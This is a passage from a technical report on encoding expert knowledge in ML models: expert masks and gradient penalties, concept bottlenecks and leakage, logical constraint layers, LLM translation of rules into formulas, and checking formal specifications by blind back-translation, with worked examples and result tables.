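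Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also control who has access, limit reuse, keep the data from other parties and record why they needed it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that only use high-risk systems and to other kinds of AI, and postponing the high-risk rules. The proposal kept these safeguards, so the lender can plan around them, but its lawyers should check the current consolidated text to see who may use the exception and from what date.

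The Act also requires providers to delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This protects applicants from later misuse of the data. But a lender that finds a new stand-in three years later may no longer be able to tell whom it refused unfairly. American hospitals could backdate waiting times because they still had records of each candidate's race.

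## Letting experts mark the evidence a model should rely on

If a radiologist objects to the label in the corner of a scan, developers can't just leave out a column, because the model receives the scan as a single grid of pixels. When the label identifies the hospital, and one hospital treats sicker patients than the others, a model can predict disease partly by recognising that hospital's label. The lender has the same problem with a bank statement that shows a donation to a mosque.

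The simplest remedy is to crop out the label. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) argues that developers who know about a misleading cue should remove it and train on clean data. This isn't always possible, because a label can overlap the patient's shoulder or appear in a different place on each machine's scans. Developers may also discover a cue only after training a model on it, and they then need a way to incorporate the expert's objection into training.

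### What an expert can mark

A radiologist can mark a region that the model should ignore, or name a feature that must count towards the diagnosis. Experts can also weight the evidence. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who rates a raised white blood cell count at 0.8, fever at 0.4 and patient history at 0.2. The doctor can also name an intermediate concept, such as an irregular heart rhythm, that they infer from the raw trace and then use in the diagnosis. Experts can also write free text, but then someone has to extract a rule from it.

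These forms aren't interchangeable, since some forbid the model from using a region and others require it to use a feature. Dix and colleagues also point out that people's reasons are often local to a particular decision. A hiring panel may choose one candidate for a doctorate and many publications, and another for long experience in industry. A developer who turned the first explanation into a general rule would misrepresent how the panel chooses.

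### Penalising sensitivity to the wrong evidence

Much of the later research builds on a method for regions to ignore, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) described in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The expert supplies a mask A, a table of zeros and ones in which Aₙⱼ = 1 means that input j is irrelevant in case n. In an image, each pixel is an input. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

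The first term is ordinary prediction error, where yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. The derivative in the second term measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if one input changed slightly. This term applies a penalty only where the mask is 1, and the weight λ₁ sets how much the expert's objection counts relative to prediction error. The third term discourages large values of the model's parameters θ.

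Suppose a simple model reduces each chest scan to two numbers, the cloudiness of the lung (x₁) and the brightness of the corner label (x₂). It predicts disease with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the current weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. For a patient who has the disease and whose inputs are both 1, z = 3 and p ≈ 0.953, so the model is right, but mostly because of the label.

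The prediction error is −log 0.953, or 0.05. With two classes, the derivative for the label is w₂(1 − 2p) = −1.81, and its square is 3.28. If λ₁ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.33. Weights of w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0 would give the same p with no penalty. Without the penalty, a training step of size 0.5 would raise the label's weight from 2 to 2.02, because a larger weight reduces the error. With the penalty, the same step lowers it to 1.83, and later steps raise w₁ to compensate.

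Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding sensitivity to the right evidence because a model that is already confident should barely react to small changes even in relevant inputs, and nobody knows in advance how large the reaction should be. They penalized sensitivity to the masked pixels rather than deleting them because experts' masks may be imprecise.

Developers can't choose λ₁ the usual way, by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data, because the held-out scans carry the same labels. The recommendation is to raise λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too high, the model doesn't learn from the correct answers and does no better than guessing.

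The main test used a standard set of handwritten digits, with a small grey square added to a corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the mask covered the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on the original digits.

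Marking can take fairly little work. On a set of toy images with two equally good rules, masks on about 5% of the training images were enough to switch the model from one rule to the other. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 marked images (0.2%) were enough. If nobody knows what to mark, developers can train a model, mask whatever it relied on most, train another and repeat. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that rely on different evidence.

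### Correcting explanations of individual cases

A radiologist can mark a misleading cue only after noticing it. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues therefore put the expert inside the training loop, a method they call explanatory interactive learning. The model predicts the answer for one case, and a program produces an explanation of the prediction, such as a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. If the answer is wrong, the expert corrects it. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the expert marks the irrelevant parts. The developers then retrain the model and move on to the next case.

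They can apply the correction with a penalty like Ross's or with counterexamples, which are copies of the case that keep the same answer but scramble the marked part. Counterexamples work with any kind of model. On pictures of clothing with misleading corner patches, one counterexample per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty. The corrections in that test came from a simulated expert who never made a mistake.

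For a more realistic trial, the researchers photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They used ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. A network told the two groups apart with 99% accuracy on the hyperspectral images, which seemed suspiciously high for such a hard task. Heatmaps showed that it often recognised infected samples from the agar, the jelly the discs were lying on. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, but this cue would be missing in a farmer's field.

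A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so the team masked everything except the leaf and retrained. Accuracy on the hyperspectral images fell to 95%, and the heatmaps moved to the leaf spots. The team had no test images without the misleading background, so they replaced it with a uniform value in two different ways:

| Background replaced with | Before correction | After correction |
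|---|---|---|
| The average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| The average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction only partly worked on the ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, but the network still used the background to some extent at every penalty setting. Schramowski and colleagues think the colour images contained too little information about the disease for the network to classify them without the background. The biologist had also made only one decision, which applied to every image. A requirement that varied from case to case would have taken much more of the biologist's time, and the researchers leave open how many corrections a model needs.

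### Making predictions pass through named concepts

Developers can also build the expert's vocabulary into the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model into two stages. The first scores concepts that experts have named, and the second predicts the outcome from those scores alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten signs that radiologists already use to grade arthritis, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that score, and the model predicts the grade again from the corrected score.

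The knee model predicted the grade slightly better than an ordinary network. But the restriction reduced accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 features such as wing colour. The ordinary network got 17.5% of the birds wrong, compared with 24% for a bottleneck model with separately trained stages.

Leaving a hospital's label off the list of concepts doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it. The concept scores are usually probabilities, which can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as leakage. A radiologist reads both 0.91 and 0.97 as "bone spur present", but the second stage can use the difference between them to make its prediction.

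Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how much extra information concept scores can leak. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a model to decide whether the remaining digits were odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both questions was always no, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, because the scores also reflected how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. This happened even though the researchers had trained the first stage without reference to odd and even numbers, so its training did not reward it for encoding that information.

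Leakage gets worse when the list lacks a concept the model needs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so the model can learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then changes that information too, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

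Rounding every score to yes or no removes much of the leakage, but not all of it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports experiments in which concepts with no bearing on the answer gave high accuracy as probabilities and close to 50% after rounding. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data; ten of them allow 1,024 combinations.

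*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because experts can rarely list every concept a task needs. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a strict model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 extra unnamed channels identified 73.3% and still responded properly when someone corrected a concept.

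This is a good argument if the concepts are a vocabulary for working with the model. It doesn't help an expert who meant the list to limit what evidence the model may use, because the hospital's label could reach the model's prediction through any of the 500 channels. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. Developers can also learn from the strict model's poor score that the list is incomplete, and ask the expert what is missing.

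A developer can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. If the predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test and one other, and finds no sign of leakage in its own new design but strong leakage in an existing type of model that passes on continuous scores.

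### Whether penalties teach the right reasons

A model penalized for relying on one wrong reason can still rely on another. Tao and Shokri argue that this is the basic weakness of the penalty methods, and that pointing to the right evidence is easier than listing every possible mistake. They add that the two parts of the loss can conflict, so the model learns slowly or settles on a poor solution.

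In their alternative, the expert marks a small region that is enough to justify the answer, such as the beak that distinguishes a blue grosbeak from an indigo bunting. Training alternates between reducing prediction error as usual and adjusting an extra layer so that the features the model extracts from the whole image resemble those it extracts from the marked region alone.

New test images, in which only the intended rule would work, showed what the models had learned. For instance, models that had learned to tell cartoon foxes from cats by head shape should also tell plain triangles from circles. The table shows average accuracy over 30 models of each kind, trained on equal numbers of images from each class.

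| Training images | New test | Labels only | Ross's penalty | Tao and Shokri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 foxes and cats | Triangle or circle | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | Triangle or circle | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 50 triangles | Which way a pentagon points | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

The penalty did worse than no expert input in all three rows, though it did slightly better in some other comparisons. This is strong evidence against relying on it when data is scarce. It is weaker evidence against the original claim, which was about a known cue that misleads the model, because the foxes and cats had no such cue in this test. When Tao and Shokri added misleading squares, their own method again did better. But their datasets were small and mostly artificial, and they concede that their method can't make a model use only the right reasons.

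Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, tried to make the penalty more selective. Their program divides an image into 50 regions and searches for the few that best preserve the prediction when shown alone and most weaken it when removed. If the most influential region lies outside the expert's mask, training penalises its contribution. A second penalty applies to later regions outside the mask only if they add support for the prediction. Both penalties apply only when the model is already right and confident.

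They compared this with ordinary training, with Ross's penalty, and with two controls that used the same masks only to alter the training images. One control blanked out backgrounds at random, and the other pasted objects onto different backgrounds. Averaging the reported accuracies over three models and two datasets gives:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.2% |
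| Ross's penalty | 66.9% |
| Pasting onto other backgrounds | 67.4% |
| Blanking out backgrounds | 67.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 68.6% |

The new method did best, but editing the images alone achieved about three quarters of its gain over ordinary training. A developer who already has the experts' masks should probably try editing the images first.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often the most important region fell on the marked object. For one network on one dataset, this rose from 45% to 56%, and for another from 46% to 47%. Higher overlap didn't always come with higher accuracy. In one comparison, Schramowski and colleagues' method raised overlap from 87% to 91% while accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

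The same team tried their method on an agent that taps buttons on a phone screen, where the mask was the correct button. Successful taps rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. Every success rate in the comparison is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests 65 test tasks and a gain of three taps, from a single training run. When the team trained the agent only to tap successfully, it reached 87.7%, but its overlap with the correct button fell from 82% to 77%.

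### Explanations as a compliance check

Overlap between a heatmap and the marked region doesn't prove that the model depends on that region, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading their own overlap scores as if it did. A requirement such as "the heatmap must fall on the lung in 95% of scans" therefore constrains only the explanation. Tao and Shokri also cite earlier work in which many popular kinds of heatmap failed basic sanity checks.

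Derivatives are more dependable in one respect because they come directly from the model, but they describe only its response to very small changes. Suppose the output jumps when the label's brightness passes 0.5, and every scan has a brightness of either 0 or 1. The derivative is then zero on every scan, yet erasing the label could reverse the diagnosis. The penalty in the two-number model above can fail for a different reason. When p is exactly 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the penalty disappears however heavily the model relies on the label.

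Training a model against an explanation makes that explanation less useful for checking the model. If developers penalise the model until its heatmaps look right, a clean heatmap may mean only that the penalty changed the heatmaps, not the evidence the model uses. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring overlap with explanation methods they hadn't used in training, and the overlap improved in five of six comparisons. An auditor should at least do the same.

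A mask also specifies which parts of an image a model may use, but not which features within them. Two hospitals' scanners can leave different grain across the whole image, including the lungs. A model that identified the hospital from the grain within the lungs would still have a perfect heatmap. Datta and colleagues' method for finding proxy use was meant to catch this kind of reliance, but it can't handle networks of this size.

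A contrastive test is more direct. The radiologist's team can replace each label with another hospital's and count how many diagnoses change. The result can depend on the replacement. In the sugar beet experiment, the uncorrected model scored 81% with one artificial background and 50% with the other, so a tester who had tried only the first would have underestimated the problem. Replacements should also leave everything else intact. If the lender deletes the donation to the mosque from a bank statement, the balances no longer add up, so it is better to change the payment to a gym membership of the same amount.

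This test covers only the cues that somebody has thought of, and nobody had thought of the agar until the heatmaps highlighted it. Explanations are therefore most useful for finding cues to test. A biologist or loan officer can look through a few hundred explanations for anything odd, and the developers can then test each suspicion by changing the evidence. If a heatmap highlights the label but swapping labels doesn't change the model's output, the heatmap was probably misleading.

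People may trust a plausible explanation more than they should. In an online study of 106 people by Schramowski and colleagues, participants watched a simulated model become perfectly accurate, but those who saw explanations pointing to the wrong rule trusted it less. That reaction is sensible if the explanations are faithful, but a committee that reacts the same way to unfaithful ones could reject a sound model or approve one that relies on the label. The hospital's specification should therefore set its limit on the swap test, for instance by requiring that exchanging labels change no more than 1% of diagnoses.

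## Translating expert rules into logical constraints

Experts can often identify impossible answers even when they can't identify the right one, as with the diabetes rule from Giunchiglia and colleagues' manifesto. Unlike a mask, which limits the evidence a model can use, such a rule limits the predictions it can make.

In logic, the diabetes rule is "diabetes within five years ⇒ diabetes within ten", where ⇒ means "if … then". The two yes-or-no predictions can combine in four ways, and the rule forbids only the combination of yes for five years and no for ten. Any rule about a fixed list of yes-or-no statements likewise divides the possible combinations into permitted and forbidden ones. The difficult part is finding a formula that permits exactly the combinations the expert intended.

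### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is one of the easiest constraints for an expert to state. It means that raising one input never moves the prediction in the wrong direction. The lender already has such a rule, that more debt must never lower the estimated risk. If r(d, z) is the estimated risk for someone with debts d and other details z, the rule is

r(d′, z) ≥ r(d, z) whenever d′ > d.

A loan officer can supply this without knowing how the model works, and without putting a number on how much debt matters.

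If a simple model adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, developers can guarantee the rule for every possible applicant just by keeping the weight on debt at zero or above. With a neural network, they can instead raise each training applicant's debts a little and penalise the network whenever its estimate falls. This penalty is easy to add to training, but it covers only the applicants and increases the developers tried.

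The formula's meaning depends on which other details z includes. If z includes monthly repayments, the formula compares two people who owe different amounts but repay the same amount each month. An officer who thinks of "more debt" probably pictures higher repayments too, so the developers should ask which details the officer would hold fixed.

### A penalty in training or a filter on the output

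Many rules connect several predictions about the same case. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, use the example of a network that looks at an image of a road and makes three yes-or-no predictions: the light is green, the road is clear, and the car moves forward. Their rule K is

(green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward,

where ∧ means "and". It forbids one of the eight combinations, a green light and a clear road with a car that stays put.

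One way to use K is a training penalty called the semantic loss:

L = −log Σ_{y ⊨ K} Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the image, y is one combination of answers, and y ⊨ K means that y satisfies the rule. The product Π multiplies the network's probabilities for the separate answers, which gives the probability of the whole combination if the answers are independent. The sum Σ adds these products over every permitted combination. The penalty is zero when the network puts all its probability on permitted combinations, and it grows as more goes to forbidden ones.

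Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a green light, 0.8 to a clear road and 0.3 to moving forward. The forbidden combination (green light, clear road, not moving forward) has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. That leaves 0.496 for the other seven combinations, so the penalty is −log 0.496, or 0.70. Training reduces this penalty along with the ordinary prediction error. The rule has no effect after training, so the network can still predict a forbidden combination.

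A semantic probabilistic layer is stricter. It sits on top of the network and filters every prediction, in training and in use:

p(y | x; K) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z

In this formula, q is the probability the network gives to a combination before the layer applies the rule. The factor c is 1 for permitted combinations and 0 for forbidden ones, and Z is the total probability that remains, so dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. In the example, the most likely combination was the forbidden one, a green light, a clear road and a stationary car, at 0.504. The layer sets its probability to zero and divides the other seven by 0.496, which makes a green light, a clear road and a moving car the most likely combination, at 0.44.

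The layer also changes the predictions about the road. It lowers the probability of a green light from 0.9 to 0.80 and that of a clear road from 0.8 to 0.60, because "not green" and "not clear" each satisfy the rule, as "forward" does. The layer guarantees that the three answers are consistent with one another, but all three could still be wrong.

### What the traffic-light rule permits

Bortolotti and colleagues explain their rule by writing that the car "can" move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. This wording suggests permission, but their formula requires the car to move under those conditions. The formula also permits the car to move on red, because an "if" rule is satisfied whenever its condition is false.

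Someone stating this rule for a real car would more likely mean that the car may move forward *only if* the light is green and the road is clear, which is written forward ⇒ (green ∧ clear). The comparison below is my own calculation, not the paper's.

| Light green | Road clear | Car moves | Printed formula | "Only if" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted | Permitted |
| Yes | Yes | No | Forbidden | Permitted |
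| Yes | No | Yes | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Yes | No | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| No | Yes | Yes | Permitted | Forbidden |
| No | Yes | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| No | No | Yes | Permitted | Forbidden |
| No | No | No | Permitted | Permitted |

The printed formula permits seven combinations, the "only if" rule permits five, and four are permitted by both. If the expert meant the "only if" rule, the formula's precision is 4/7 (57% of the combinations it permits are right) and its recall is 4/5 (it permits 80% of the combinations it should).

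The difference could affect whether the car stops. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.1 to a green light, 0.9 to a clear road and 0.6 to moving forward. With a layer built on the printed formula, the most likely combination is that the light isn't green, the road is clear and the car moves, with probability 0.50. With the "only if" rule, the most likely combination has the same light and road but a stationary car, with probability 0.71.

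The expert might also have meant both rules, so that the car moves if and only if the light is green and the road is clear. Then only the four combinations that both rules allow are correct, and the printed formula's recall rises to 100%. The formula is just an illustration in the paper, and the driving tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues tested use "if and only if". But a developer can't tell from the word "can" which reading the expert intended.

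To find out, the developer can ask about the four combinations on which the first two rules disagree, for example, "The light is red, the road is clear and the car moves. Is that allowed?" A driving instructor can answer this without knowing logical notation. Pathologists answered much the same kind of question when working with ripple-down rules.

### Asking a language model to write the formula

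Few domain experts can write logical formulas, and interviewing them for their rules has always been slow. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could translate rules into formulas. They built 18 tasks, each with a reference formula and between 9 and 102 yes-or-no variables. The tasks include grading chest X-rays by severity, choosing driving actions, checking small sudoku grids and finding a path across a map.

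The language model got a description of the rule and a list of the variables with their meanings. It wrote a formula and had up to five chances to correct syntax errors. A program then counted the combinations that the model's formula and the reference had in common, as in the traffic-light table. This is fairer than comparing the text of the two formulas, because there are many ways to write the same rule. For large tasks, the program estimated the counts.

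The main score, F1, combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is twice the number of shared combinations divided by the sum of the two formulas' totals, so the traffic-light formula would get 2 × 4 / (7 + 5) = 0.67 against the "only if" rule. The table gives average scores on the 18 tasks for five of the 11 models, all with detailed descriptions.

| Language model | Average over ten settings | Best setting |
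|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| gemma4-31b | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| qwen3-32b | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| qwen3-8b | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| gemma3-27b | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The settings differ in answer format and in whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Models did better when they wrote a short Python program with a constraint library (0.58 on average) than when they wrote directly in the numerical format that logic solvers read (0.36). The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each model's best setting after seeing its scores on the same 18 tasks. But they tested only models with downloadable weights and at most 117 billion parameters, and the strongest models available now would probably do better.

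Scores also depend on the kind of rule. gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.96 on logic puzzles that other researchers had generated from formulas, but 0.32 on a collection of scheduling and similar problems, whose formulas are far larger.

Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that experts can inspect and correct the generated formulas. That is realistic for the X-ray task, whose reference formula has 27 clauses. But the largest reference formula has 129,648 clauses, although its rule is only that two images share a pattern of shapes or colours. For a formula that long, an expert would have to review the Python program or the original description instead.

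### How much detail the expert has to give

The researchers wrote two descriptions of every task. For the X-rays, the detailed one assigns a code to each number of findings: healthy for none, green for one, yellow for two, orange for three and red for four. The shorter one gives the code as depending on the number of findings, "from 0 healthy, to 4 red code", so the reader has to infer the codes for one, two and three.

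Averaged over all models and settings, detailed descriptions raised the score from 0.33 to 0.46. The effect was clearer for gpt-oss-120b, the strongest of the three models whose formulas were later used in networks. Its formula matched the reference exactly on 16 of the 18 tasks with detailed descriptions and on 9 with shorter ones, though with the shorter ones the comparison for one more task was too large to finish. People who know a rule well tend to describe it briefly, so someone still has to ask them follow-up questions.

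The detailed descriptions also list facts that the language model should leave out of the formula. In the driving tasks, one of these is that red and green lights are never on together. In this report's terms, that is a domain assumption. Adding it to the formula would rule out any output with both lights on, so if a junction showed a red light for one lane and a green light for another, the layer could never give the correct answer, however clear the image was.

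A background assumption left outside the formula can also rule out cases that the formula permits. In the reference rules, the car stops if there is a red light, traffic sign or obstacle. Otherwise, it moves forward if there is a green light, a vehicle to follow or a clear road. The formula alone permits the car to do neither when there is no obstacle but the road isn't "clear". The background note rules this out by defining a clear road as one without obstacles. The formula and the domain assumption therefore have to stay together, and a developer who reuses the formula elsewhere should check that "clear" still means the same thing.

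### Rules that are too strict or too permissive

To see whether mistakes in the formulas mattered, Bortolotti and colleagues built semantic probabilistic layers from the formulas and trained a network for each task. They compared its predictions with those of a similar network that used the reference formula. With detailed descriptions, the prediction score (again an F1 between 0 and 1) fell by less than 0.03 on average. With the shorter descriptions, it fell by 0.12 to 0.15, depending on the language model. These averages exclude cases with no usable result. Even with detailed descriptions, the two smaller language models had 6 and 7 such cases among the 18 tasks, sometimes because no combination could satisfy their formula.

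A formula can go wrong by forbidding combinations it should permit (too strict) or by permitting ones it should forbid (too permissive). These examples show how differently the two mistakes affected predictions:

| Task and description | Error in the formula | Combinations permitted, relative to the reference | Change in prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path across a map, detailed | Too permissive | 1.75 times | −0.03 |
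| Objects in photographs, short | Too permissive | 19 times | −0.07 |
| Patterns of shapes, detailed | Too strict | 0.02 times | −0.11 |
| Chest X-rays, short | Too strict | 0.94 times | −0.27 |
| Patterns of shapes, short | Too strict | 0.02 times | −0.36 |

Four X-ray findings can be present or absent in 16 combinations, each with one correct code. The formula's ratio of 0.94 means that it left out only one of the 16, but the prediction score still fell from 0.54 to 0.26.

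A constraint layer gives any combination the rules forbid a probability of zero. If that combination is the correct answer, the network cannot predict it, whatever the image shows. Such examples also disrupt training, because the network learns by minimising −log p for the correct answer, which is infinite when p is zero. Adding more examples of the combination doesn't help, because each one has the same infinite loss.

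When a formula is too permissive, the network can still learn from examples that the extra combinations are rare. The photograph formula permitted 19 times too many combinations, yet the network's score fell by only 0.07. Networks whose formulas matched the reference exactly lost about as much on that task. Retraining accounts for some of these differences, since equivalent formulas can produce layers with different internal structures. On the sudoku task, networks with exactly correct formulas scored from 0.05 above the reference to 0.49 below it. A single row of the table is therefore weak evidence, but the contrast is consistent with how the layer works.

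Permissive rules are sensible if the aim is a good average score, but an expert usually asks for a rule because of cases that the average doesn't reflect. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that their result concerns data like the training data. A network that has learned from careful drivers will seldom predict moving on red in ordinary traffic, with or without a rule. The rule would matter in a scene unlike any in training, where a permissive formula would still allow that prediction.

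The results for driving videos show how a good average score can hide rule violations. Each road user or traffic light in these videos has labels for what it is, where it is and what it is doing. The prediction score fell by 0.09 whether gpt-oss-120b wrote its formula from the detailed description or the short one. Every prediction obeyed the reference rules with the formula from the detailed description, but 12% broke at least one rule with the formula from the short description. If the expert requires predictions to obey the rules, a tester has to count violations separately.

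Both mistakes are milder with the semantic loss. A rule that is too strict biases the network against some correct answers, but enough examples can overcome the bias. A rule that is too permissive gives less guidance. The developer loses the guarantee, but that may be wise while nobody is sure the formula is right.

### What the benchmark supplied in advance

Bortolotti and colleagues gave the language models a predefined list of symbols so that they could test the translation separately from the choice of symbols. In the driving task, the list already included a variable for "the road ahead is clear", so the task didn't test whether the models could identify clear roads as relevant or define what counted as one. But disputes are often about which symbols to choose, as with the lender's "background".

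The descriptions also came from two of the researchers rather than from real experts. Each wrote independently, posing first as an expert and then as a non-expert who knew the task. They compared their versions clause by clause until they agreed. A real loan officer or radiologist would probably be less consistent, and would leave out things that seem too obvious to mention.

Even these careful descriptions contain a contradiction. The detailed description for the driving videos requires anything pushing an object to be a pedestrian, but much further down, its list of pairs that can't occur together includes "pedestrian and pushing an object". Together, the two rules mean that nothing can push an object, so a layer built on a faithful translation could never apply that label to someone pushing a pram. The reference formula came from the video dataset's creators, so the error may not have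 affected it.

This would have been easy to catch by checking the formula itself. A logic solver can check whether each variable is "yes" in at least one permitted combination and "no" in at least one other. If "pushing an object" is never "yes", somebody should go back to the expert. This test is useful outside a benchmark, where there won't be a reference formula, because it doesn't need one.

### Translating the formula back into English

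A solver can't catch a formula that is consistent but expresses the wrong rule. Software engineers have the same problem when they prove that a program meets a formal specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet it.

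The tool claimcheck uses two language models to check whether a formal specification matches its English requirement. The first translates the formal text into English but is not given the requirement. The second, the judge, compares that translation with the requirement but is not given the formal text. Amster and colleagues argue for this separation because a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to interpret the formal text as a specification for sorting.

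In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array (an ordered list of values). The formal contract has the right structure but the wrong index. In the blind translation, the result contains every element except the last, and the judge reports that the contract removes an element from the wrong end.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts. Of these, 362 are contracts for short programs in the language Dafny, and the other 2,872 are statements of competition mathematics problems in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. For mismatches, they used pairs in which one side had been damaged, for instance by negating a theorem or changing a number. They also included 1,029 rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as a double negation, so that a judge could not score well just by flagging texts that looked edited.

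The score is the average of the percentage of faithful texts that the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful texts that it rejects.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with guidance | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The guidance lists harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. The judge in claimcheck also gets this list, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The gain over that row is 4.2 to 6.0 points.

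Keeping the translator blind to the requirement seems to matter. When Amster and colleagues let it see the requirement, the share of unfaithful texts that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, as one would expect if the translator had started to describe what the text should mean rather than what it does mean.

Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from accepting more of the faithful texts. On the Lean statements, it caught 88.4% of the 665 unfaithful ones and missed about 77, while the guided single model caught 95.9% and missed about 27. A team that cares most about catching wrong rules might prefer the single model for Lean statements, despite its extra false alarms.

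The advantage also shrinks as the judge gets stronger. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges, using a version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the formal text. With a weaker judge, gpt-5.6-luna, this version gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over a single model without guidance. With the strongest, gemini-3.7-flash, it gained only 0.6 to 3.9 points, and the two methods were within a point once the single model had the guidance too. This version had done worse than the blind one in the main experiment, so the blind one may keep more of its advantage with stronger judges. But Mathesis, an earlier comparison they cite, found that a round trip through English did worse than showing one model both texts (F1 of 0.65 against 0.85).

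Many of the test's mistakes were also easy to spot. Plain negations make up 92% of the unfaithful texts in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq. Confusing "if" with "only if" is subtler and probably more typical of the mistakes made in translating an expert's rule.

### Sending the translation to the expert

The test covers only programs and theorems, so it doesn't show how well claimcheck would work on constraints for a learned model, but the method could be applied to them. A blind translation of the traffic-light formula might read "whenever the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". The expert who stated the rule could judge the translation, since they would know whether a car may wait at a green light.

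*What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026), a study of software settings, gives some idea of how much work this would take. The researchers had a language model draft rules about which settings make a program run well, then asked specialists to correct them by email. Each specialist needed 6 to 10 short exchanges over 5 to 17 days. By comparison, knowledge engineers in the 1980s expected to get 5 to 10 rules per expert per day.

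The corrected rules ranked among the best methods on seven of eight tasks, while unchecked rules did no better than simple alternatives. However, a free search method that used neither a language model nor an expert also ranked among the best on seven. The study is therefore stronger evidence that experts can correct rules quickly than that the corrections are worth making. Experts may have more to add when a rule expresses what people want, such as whether a car is allowed to move, because a search can find settings that run fast but can't discover that kind of rule.

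An expert who approves the translation of a rule into logic has approved only a relationship between labels. A proof that ordinary software meets its specification establishes what the software will do, but a learned model can satisfy the rule "the car proceeds only if the light is green" and still drive through a red light if the network labels that light green. The rule therefore depends on grounding, which ties the label "green" to what the camera records.

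## Specifying concepts that can be recognised but not defined

Traffic lights are fairly easy to ground because authorities standardise their colours and layout, but pedestrians have no standard appearance. An automated car should detect every pedestrian near it. Almost anyone can point to the pedestrians in a photograph of a street, but writing a rule that picks out the same people from the pixels is far harder.

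ISO 26262, the main safety standard for software in cars, assumes that engineers can completely specify what each safety-critical component must do. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the checks the standard recommends and estimated that about half are unusable without a specification. Training images can't replace a specification, because they are a finite list of cases, while a specification also covers cases nobody has photographed.

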